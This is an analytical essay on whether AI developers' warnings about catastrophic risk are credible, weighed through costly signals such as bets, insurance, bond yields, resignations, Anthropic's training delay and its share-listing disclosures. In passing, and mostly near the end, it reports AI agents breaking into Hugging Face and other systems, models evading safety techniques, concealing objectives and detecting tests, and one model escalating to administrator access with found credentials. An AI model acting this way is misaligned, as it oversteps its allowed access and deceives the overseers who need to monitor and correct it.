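Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets, and convincing lawmakers that its models are safe would save it $300 million in regulatory costs. It could offer to pay for all the harm its models cause, whoever is at fault. If a disaster would do $5 billion of damage, a company that puts the chance at 0.1% would make the offer because it expects to pay only $5 million. A company that puts the chance at 10% would expect to pay $500 million, which is more than the $300 million it would save.

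An offer to accept liability is a weaker signal when the damages would exceed what the company can pay. A startup with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so even if it puts the chance of disaster at 10%, it expects to pay only $100 million and still makes the offer. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay money it doesn't have. The signal is also weaker for a rich company if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway, since a promise to pay more adds nothing to a total loss. A company that privately expected human extinction could accept unlimited liability for it at no cost, because nobody would be left to sue.

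A company's binding offer to accept liability can show that it doesn't expect a $5 billion accident, but it can't show whether the company expects the end of the world. An executive's statement that the company would pay is weaker evidence, because it doesn't commit the company to paying.

Selling insurance is a similar test. Someone who sells $1 billion of cover against an AI disaster for $10 million a year makes money, on average, if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1%. On average, the seller would keep $9 million a year if the chance were 0.1%, and lose $90 million a year if it were 10%. A sceptical investor who won't back such a policy may just dislike large risks, but one who does back it has made a more definite claim than that AI risk is "overhyped". The insurer must hold enough money to pay a claim, because otherwise it can collect premiums for years and go bankrupt when the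 disaster happens.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines whether insurance would make frontier developers more careful. Insurance can make a company less careful, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to prevent them (moral hazard). Insurers can counter this by monitoring customers, charging riskier ones more, leaving customers with part of each loss, or refusing coverage. Whether insurance makes developers more careful overall depends on which effect is larger.

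Trout finds that AI companies could improve safety considerably. They are racing for market share, and safety research costs a lot up front while much of its benefit goes to competitors. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so each has too little reason to prevent one. He also thinks young industries tend to attract overconfident founders. But he doesn't expect useful insurance to appear on its own, since ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes.

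His remedy is a narrow legal requirement that would lead to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, covering a few major developers against catastrophic risks. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure. This matters for credibility as well as safety, because a company insured by its own subsidiary still pays for its accidents with its own money, whereas a mutual's other members would have to pay for them and would want to know how likely they were. The premium would then be a risk estimate from people who lose money if it is too low.

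Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in laws that require AI insurance. He states that it did not pay for the research, and his preferred remedy, a single mutual owned by the developers, might leave his employer with little business, so he isn't simply making a sales pitch. But extinction estimates are hard to judge because there is no record to check them against, and even a good insurer would have that problem. An insurer could price a large cyberattack much more credibly than an AI takeover, and no mutual could pay claims after human extinction.

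### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on extinction can never collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance. He gave him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface by then.

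Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the $100 he received equals what he expects to repay. With *p* as the chance that the world ends this way,

$$100=(1-p)\times 200\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.5$$

So a pessimist who accepts the bet appears to put the risk above 50%, but interest makes this inference unreliable. A sum that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, and Caplan said he saw the bet mainly as one on real interest rates (rates after inflation) staying below that. In a comment on his post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan.

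Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is a weak signal that he expects the world to end. Caplan gave him money up front, to be repaid at an effective rate of 5.5% above inflation if the world survives. Yudkowsky wouldn't have to repay a bank loan after the end of the world either. Anyone who can borrow at a lower rate, or who has savings to spend, therefore has a less expensive way to get money to spend now, however likely they think the end is, so even a convinced pessimist with good credit should turn the bet down.

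Yudkowsky also warned in the comments that his side of the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and Yudkowsky half-jokingly wanted to use that record to keep the world intact. Another reader pointed out that the stakes were trivial, and $100 is little to pay for publicity for someone known for predicting doom.

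Caplan made a second, similar bet in 2026 with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Doubling money in under four years takes a return of at least 19% a year, roughly what a credit card charges. Colbourn will have borrowed at that rate if he is wrong, so his acceptance is better evidence of conviction than Yudkowsky's, though the stake is only $250.

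Taking the optimist's side of these bets reveals even less about what someone believes. A bet shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below its break-even point. Caplan finds the idea of extinction by AI absurd, but on the simple calculation anyone who put the risk below 50% could have taken his side. That includes some of the best-known people warning about AI, such as Hinton, at 10–20%, and Amodei, even if his 25% meant extinction.

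Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. The argument is weak against most of the estimates in this debate. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction over ten years also expects a 90% chance of having to repay the loan. The risk is equivalent to lowering the yearly interest rate by about one percentage point, which is too little to justify heavy borrowing. The argument has more force against people who say 80% or 95%. They can reply that banks won't lend much without security, or that they care more about the futures in which people survive and don't want to be bankrupt in them.

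A bet is a much more credible signal of belief when the winner can collect. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, so they break even if the chance of that is 20%. The stakes are large enough that losing would hurt, and everyone should be able to pay in 2034 whichever side wins. But the bet is about how powerful AI becomes, and someone who expects explosive growth may not expect a catastrophe.

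### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets can gather the beliefs of millions of people who have never stated an estimate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then have to be offered more. In the simplest version,

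$$r=\rho+\delta+\gamma g$$

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and *γ* at 1, the rate is 3%.

In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. To support the link between real interest rates and growth, they use inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional forecasts for 89 countries in their paper.

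Under this formula, low interest rates are much stronger evidence against a boom than against a disaster. If investors were sure of 30% growth, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, the rate in the example would be 31%. If they believed Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years, the rate would rise only from 3% to about 4%, a change that many other things can cause. Investors could therefore believe most of the stated estimates of extinction without anyone noticing it in bond rates.

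A high interest rate also wouldn't show whether investors fear AI or have high hopes for it, because both can raise rates. Even the effect of hope is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it depends on the kind of economic growth AI brings. If AI creates goods that people can't buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them, which would lower rates.

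The most direct evidence so far is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

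Under a standard model, the bond market's reaction to the average release implies that investors lowered either their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd if faster AI progress had made investors think both were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including expectations that the gains will go to rich households, which save most of them, and that the government's finances will improve. They say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it can't show whether they are frightened.

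Prices may also fail to reflect a fear that some investors hold. A trader who is certain of extinction can bet on rising interest rates, but the bet pays only if other traders become worried while there is still time to spend the money. And because an interest rate is an average over everyone in the market, it can't show whether Amodei believes his own 25% estimate.

### Belief and truth

Even a perfect signal proves only that the speaker believes a claim, not that it is true. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. Hardly anyone would have done that without believing the prediction, but it was wrong.

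How much a costly act should change a listener's estimate of a danger depends on what the sender knows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. An engineer who has seen unpublished test results has a 60% chance of becoming alarmed if it is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. If a costly act proves that the engineer is alarmed, the listener should raise the estimate to 56%. For someone whose alarm comes mostly from friends, as Karpf suspects of AI safety researchers, the chances of becoming alarmed might be 30% if the danger is real and 25% if it isn't. Even if that person proved their alarm by giving up everything they own, the listener should raise the estimate only to 34%.

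## Costly acts by AI researchers and companies

Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon all left AI companies and warned the public, but they gave up very different things. Anthropic's record is harder to interpret because in the autumn of 2026 it both delayed training a model for safety reasons and carried out the largest stock market listing on record. Five questions help in comparing such acts: what loss the act caused, who bore it, whether outsiders could see it, whether someone who didn't believe in the danger would have done the same, and what the actor gained.

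### Three resignations

Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google, and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. His departure was widely reported, but he gave up little by leaving. He was 75, and ten years earlier he and two of his students had sold their start-up to Google for $44 million. He has since said that he wanted to retire anyway and picked the date so that he could speak freely at a conference. Many people who don't fear AI also retire at 75, so his departure alone is almost no evidence of what he believes.

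His remarks afterwards are better evidence. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, which few scientists would say for effect. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have had a grudge.

Kokotajlo risked much more when he quit OpenAI in April 2024. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He expected to lose all of it because he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The public hadn't yet heard of these agreements, so he couldn't count on praise for refusing.

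Most people who left OpenAI in those years apparently signed, and some of them must have been worried too. Suppose one in five worried leavers would refuse at that price, but only one in fifty unworried leavers would. Worried leavers are then ten times as likely to refuse, so a listener who put the chance that a leaver was worried at 50% should raise it to 91% after a refusal. An act can be strong evidence of a belief even if most people who hold the belief wouldn't do it, as long as people who don't hold it almost never would.

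OpenAI backed down within weeks and Kokotajlo kept his equity, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused. He has since become well known, which he could hardly have planned. The refusal is good evidence that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's handling of the technology, but it doesn't show that his private estimate was as high as 80%.

Coxon told *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (Mills, 2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had stayed until early November, he would have owned his first shares about two weeks before the company went public.

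The claim in that interview's headline that he "gave up his equity" needs some care, because anyone who leaves a job gives up the shares they would have earned by staying. Two more months of work would probably have earned him only a small part of his equity. If his shares vested evenly over four years, as is common, six months' service would have brought him an eighth of the total, or $500,000 on a hypothetical grant of $4 million. Mills gives no figure for the real grant. Half a million dollars would still be a lot to turn down for two months' work, and the researchers who had resigned over safety before him mostly did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

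Coxon also still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his statement about having nothing to gain covers only Anthropic. His viral warning about both companies could raise the value of that stake if Serazio is right that danger sells, or lower it if warnings lead to lawsuits and bans.

Three objections to taking Coxon seriously are that he served too briefly to know much, that he gained enormous attention, and that he brought no new evidence. The first is a weak argument against his sincerity, because people can be frightened without inside knowledge, and he had also seen OpenAI from the inside. The second would matter more if he could have expected the attention. Over 115 million views is a very large reward for someone who wants to be heard, but hardly any resignation post gets a thousandth of that. Someone planning a career as a commentator would also have been wise to collect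 the shares before resigning.

The third objection is mostly right. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He said that researchers now deal daily with models that detect when someone is testing them, but AI companies had been publishing examples for over a year. His new evidence was testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, which Hubinger backed up almost at once, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. So the resignation supports the claim that people inside these companies are sincerely afraid, but it adds little evidence about how large the danger is.

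### What Anthropic did alone

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published the first of his two essays on slowing down. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally, but the other two depend on people Amodei doesn't control.

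The evaluators were also the part of the plan that required the least sacrifice. They let others check whether a company is keeping its word, but they don't slow anything down.

Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also argued that the pause some people called for in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangerous ones. That argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI in 2023 and has one of the leading models now, so a general slowdown would suit it much better today.

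The second essay, of 30 November, offers more evidence of action. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describe several things Anthropic had already done or promised. The table compares them with what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

| Subject | What Anthropic did alone | What Amodei wants for all frontier developers |
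|---|---|---|
| Outside examiners | Took in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture | A legal duty to take them in |
| Using a new model to build the next one | A 14-day wait, as an experiment | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
| Training | Put off its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks | A power to block training past certain capability levels unless safety has kept up |
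| Release and internal use | Paused general releases until its misuse filters improved; limited staff use of one model | Compulsory tests, and a power to block releases and internal use |
| Staff | Moved over 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, after dozens earlier | Nothing comparable |

In almost every row, the voluntary act is a less demanding version of the rule. The 14-day wait, for example, is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for legislation. A company that fears AI but won't let its rivals get far ahead would probably act this way, and so would one that wants credit while giving up little.

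### The six-week training delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in training a model, from November to January, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. In a passage reprinted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. He says its main purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment. Some reports confused this delay with the paused releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats it as a delay to a model's release, but the model doesn't exist yet.

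Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks of development now therefore produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025.

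However, the company hasn't stopped its smaller-scale research, which Rojas reports will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Suppose the new model would earn $500 million a month. Releasing it six weeks late would cost about $690 million, or $460 million if the research makes up for a third of the delay. Either amount is large, but tiny for a company that investors value at around $2 trillion.

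*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By contrast, if Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait before using each new model for research, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded, which campaigns for a much longer slowdown and so has a reason to call the delay inadequate. But he also praises the 14-day wait, which Amodei presented as the smaller step.

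If Lifland is right, the delay is a weaker signal of concern than its cost suggests. When an act adds almost no safety, worried and unworried companies alike see little value in the act itself, so both will decide according to what they gain from being believed. Amodei would presumably answer that the value lies in what his staff do with the six weeks. Better protection against theft could be worth a lot to someone who fears what a thief would do with the model, but it is also worth a lot to someone who merely doesn't want a competitor to have it.

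Outsiders can't easily see any of this. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if so, which is a fair point after Coxon. A third thought that faking a pause now would ruin the company's reputation for a very minor gain. The embedded evaluators may be able to settle the question if their access extends to training schedules.

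Politics gave Anthropic another reason to look careful. The new Congress meets in January, and Johnson notes that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a top priority for the new Democratic majority. A company that feared Congress but not AI might well have waited six weeks. If a company worried about AI would wait with probability 0.6 and an unworried one with probability 0.3, the wait should raise a listener's confidence that Anthropic is worried from 50% to 67%. These probabilities are guesses, but it is hard to justify a very small one for the unworried company.

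Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the essay, which added more than $250 billion to the company's value. The rise shouldn't be credited to the delay, because the price was recovering from a fall after the listing, as Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic’s Stock Surges After IPO Slump* describes. But Amodei suffered no visible stock market loss from his announcement.

Amodei did at least meet the challenge Sacks had set in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports Sacks's view that if Anthropic and OpenAI didn't slow down on their own, their appeal had been either an attempt at regulatory capture or a psychological operation timed for the election. The delay was voluntary and didn't depend on a law passing, and Amodei announced it four weeks after the election. Sacks could still argue that six weeks is too short to count.

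### What the rivals did

According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk wrote that "Dario is right" on 12 September, an hour after the first essay appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and it released its first model that November. His agreement in 2026 required no more sacrifice than signing the letter did, and it would be much more credible only if his company acted on it.

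OpenAI has done more. It joined Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Days before Amodei's essay, it had endorsed mandatory national safety requirements and said it would continue to support state laws that strengthen safety. These positions seem inconsistent with its opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 request that the White House override state laws, but OpenAI may have changed its mind after its own agents broke into another company.

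Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This could have been expensive, since Anthropic showed two months later how much money a listing could raise. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. A company about to sell shares has to describe its problems to investors in detail, and OpenAI's included the Hugging Face breach, so even a chief executive who thought AI was perfectly safe might have put off the listing.

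Google's position is the least informative. Hassabis probably meant his praise of a competitor, since he is a Nobel laureate with nothing obvious to gain from it, but he doesn't run the parent company, and his post did not commit the company to anything.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most expensive stand in 2026 was over how the US Defense Department could use Claude, and had little to do with the chance of human extinction. The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in February it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which the government had previously done only to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Amodei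 still refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth carried out his threat, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million. The designation threatened its business with every company that sells to the military, and Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. Judges have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

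Amodei knew in advance what Anthropic would lose this time, whereas hardly anyone in 2022 could have foreseen what it would lose by delaying Claude. The act was also public. Anthropic did gain from it, since Claude went to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States that weekend and employees of rival companies publicly supported Anthropic. But inviting a government blacklisting in the hope of more downloads would have been a strange gamble.

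The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses to keep to a principle they have stated, so it makes sense to trust Amodei's promises somewhat more. But it is almost no evidence about his 25% estimate. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy could object to mass surveillance just as strongly, and someone who expects extinction might have given way on surveillance to keep the government's goodwill for larger matters. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because today's models are too unreliable for the job, but that is a much more modest claim about safety than his 25%.

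### Acts that point the other way

#### The listing and the computing contracts

On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale raised $81 billion, and the shares ended the first day up 17% (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*).

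Many people find it hard to believe that anyone would take a company public if they thought its product had a one in four chance of ruining the world. The listing gives Anthropic outside shareholders who want growth, which will make stopping harder, and it makes the founders' shares easier to sell. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain but still leaves each of them extremely rich.

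Contracts for computing power may be more informative because they run for years. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and announced $50 billion of its own data centres. That month Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Such contracts make it expensive for a company to stop training. A company that owes $12 billion a year for computing pays about $1.4 billion over six weeks whether or not it trains anything.

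The chips need not sit idle, since they can also serve customers. But these companies have bet on years of growth. A company that expected to have to stop in 2027 would try to sign shorter contracts.

#### The pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. It was the best-known promise of its kind. In February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish regular reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals. It now says it would delay development if it both was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

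Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The federal government had turned against regulation, so the laws that would have bound every developer hadn't passed. Testing had also proved less conclusive than Anthropic expected, and it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone.

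These reasons are coherent, and the change was partly foreseeable, because an earlier version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without them. But the change damages the value of the company's promises. A pledge constrains a company only if breaking it hurts, and Anthropic could rewrite this one shortly before keeping it might have required a real sacrifice. The evidence does not establish the complaint that the company never meant the pledge. An insincere company would have dropped it once it became inconvenient, but so would a sincere one that had concluded that stopping alone was useless.

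The episode is relevant to a promise Amodei makes in a parenthesis in the November essay. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic can say what it believes, so outsiders could never show that it had broken this promise.

The six-week delay adds some credibility to Anthropic's statements about risk. Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, the company voluntarily postponed a training run while its competitors carried on. Most companies have not done as much, though the old commitment could have required considerably more.

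### Why a believer might keep racing

People who keep building AI may still believe their own warnings, because stopping alone might not lower the risk. RogerDearnaley makes this argument with numbers in a reply to StanislavKrym, against the obvious objection that anyone who believed the warnings would stop. Suppose the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Dropping out would then lower the chance to 60%. A company that held these beliefs would be terrified and would beg everyone to slow down together, but it would keep building AI in the meantime.

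This leaves out the fact that Anthropic might race and lose. Suppose it has a 40% chance of getting there first, and let *s* be the chance that things go well if a rival wins while Anthropic is still competing. Racing is better than stopping when

$$0.4\times 0.8+0.6\,s>0.6\quad\Rightarrow\quad s>0.47$$

If Anthropic's presence has no effect on its rivals, *s* is 60%, and racing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 68%. But if the extra competition makes rivals so hasty that *s* drops below about 47%, Anthropic would do more good by stopping.

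Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that Anthropic's competing with other AI companies makes them more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works better when Anthropic is among the leading companies. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, which is close to the same argument.

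Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards both safety and superintelligence. He thinks the safety practices at the "top" are still far too weak to make this a good trade. Coxon's experience gives him some support. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people used to justify pushing ahead.

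China matters most to the argument. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. Lifland goes further and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the Americans are serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

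The 80% and 60% figures are also suspiciously flattering. Another reader in the same discussion expects that Amodei would put the risk below 1% if his own company built advanced AI first. Altman could easily believe the same about OpenAI. Both would then race to protect the world from each other's company, and at most one of them would be right that his own was safer.

A bad argument can still be sincere, though, and observers are trying to judge sincerity. If someone who believes in the danger and runs a leading AI company would keep racing with probability 0.9, and someone who doesn't believe in it would do so with probability 0.99, then seeing the company race should lower a listener's confidence that its head is a believer only from 50% to 48%. The critics who cite the data centres and the listing as proof of bad faith greatly overstate what they show. Defenders can't count the racing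 in Amodei's favour either, since nearly everyone in his position would do it.

Stopping development alone would be stronger evidence that a company believes its own warnings. Under the same assumptions, a company that believes them is ten times as likely to stop as one that doesn't, so stopping would raise the listener's confidence that the company is sincere to 91%. No frontier developer has done this, and for the reasons given above, even a sincere one might never do so. Until one does, listeners have to rely on the smaller acts.

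| Act | What it cost | Who paid | Could outsiders see it? | Would a non-believer have done it? | What the actor gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton leaves Google, 2023 | Little; he was 75 and well off | Hinton | Yes | Quite possibly, by retiring | Freedom to speak; a new public role |
| Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's agreement, 2024 | About $1.7 million at risk; he kept it in the end | Kokotajlo and his family | Only after press reports | Very unlikely | Freedom to criticise; later, influence |
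| Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | His first shares, due two months later; value unknown | Coxon | Yes, though the vesting terms rest on his word | Unlikely | Huge attention; he keeps his OpenAI equity |
| Anthropic takes in evaluators, autumn 2026 | Staff time, some secrecy | Anthropic | Yes, in outline | Possibly, to head off regulation | Trust; pressure on rivals to match it |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars | Anthropic and its shareholders | Hardly | Possibly, with a new Congress coming | Goodwill; better security |
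| OpenAI puts off its listing, September 2026 | Delayed access to public money | OpenAI, its investors and staff | Yes | Quite possibly | Privacy; a reputation for caution |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Up to $200 million, and billions more at risk | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, if it held the same principles | Downloads and support from AI staff |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Some of its reputation | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and so might a believer | Freedom to keep training |
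| Anthropic lists its shares, November 2026 | More pressure from shareholders | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and so might a believer | $81 billion |
| AI companies sign long computing contracts, 2025 onwards | Tens of billions of dollars or more | The companies and their investors | Mostly | Yes, and so might a believer | The means to stay in the race |

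## Warnings made under legal liability

A company can also back its statements without delaying a model or giving up a contract, by putting them in a document that people can sue over, where a lie may cost it billions. Anthropic had to do this before it could list its shares. Seven weeks before the company published its prospectus, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had risked very little by talking about extinction until then, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign a description of the danger. How much that should persuade a sceptic depends on which false statements the law punishes.

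### Liability for leaving things out

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact or omits one that investors needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, who can avoid liability only by showing that they checked the statement with reasonable care. Buyers can recover no more than the offering price, so Anthropic could owe them at most roughly the $81 billion it raised.

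Exaggerating a danger carries almost no such penalty. Investors must have lost money to sue, and those who believed an exaggerated warning either didn't buy or paid less. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, discourages long lists of generic risks, but few lawyers would tell a client to shorten one.

Suppose a sentence warning of catastrophe would put off enough buyers to cost a company $10 million, while leaving it out would cost $10 billion in lawsuits if one of its models later caused a disaster. The company should include the sentence whenever it puts the chance of that disaster above 0.1%. Human extinction wouldn't lead to any lawsuits, so the incentive comes from smaller disasters. A company that privately expects a 10% risk and one that expects 1% would both include the sentence, so an investor couldn't tell from it which company expected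 the higher risk.

A risk factor, as lawyers call each item on the list, is therefore weak evidence that a company isn't exaggerating the danger. Suppose a company that fears a catastrophe would include the warning with probability 0.99, and one that thinks the idea is nonsense would include it with probability 0.9, on its lawyers' advice. Seeing the warning then raises a reader's confidence that the company is afraid from 50% to only 52%. The warning is stronger evidence that the company isn't hiding the danger. If a candid company would include it with probability 0.99 and a secretive one with probability 0.5, the reader's confidence that the company is candid rises from 50% to 66%.

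A company can also mislead investors if its risk factors describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had found a flaw in its social network Google+ but kept describing security failures as something that might occur. Almost any AI company can safely write "Our models could cause harm", so a reader learns much more from a claim of fact such as "Our models broke into other people's systems".

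### What Anthropic told investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence that most reporters picked out. Anthropic wrote that people inside the company, outside researchers, regulators and others had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because of misalignment or a drive to preserve themselves.

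Anthropic was more specific about its own models. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, it told investors that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. The company also said that a catastrophic AI accident could do so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover it.

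Some of the listed risks had already happened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The company had already made the break-ins public, but it now has to answer to shareholders for its account of them.

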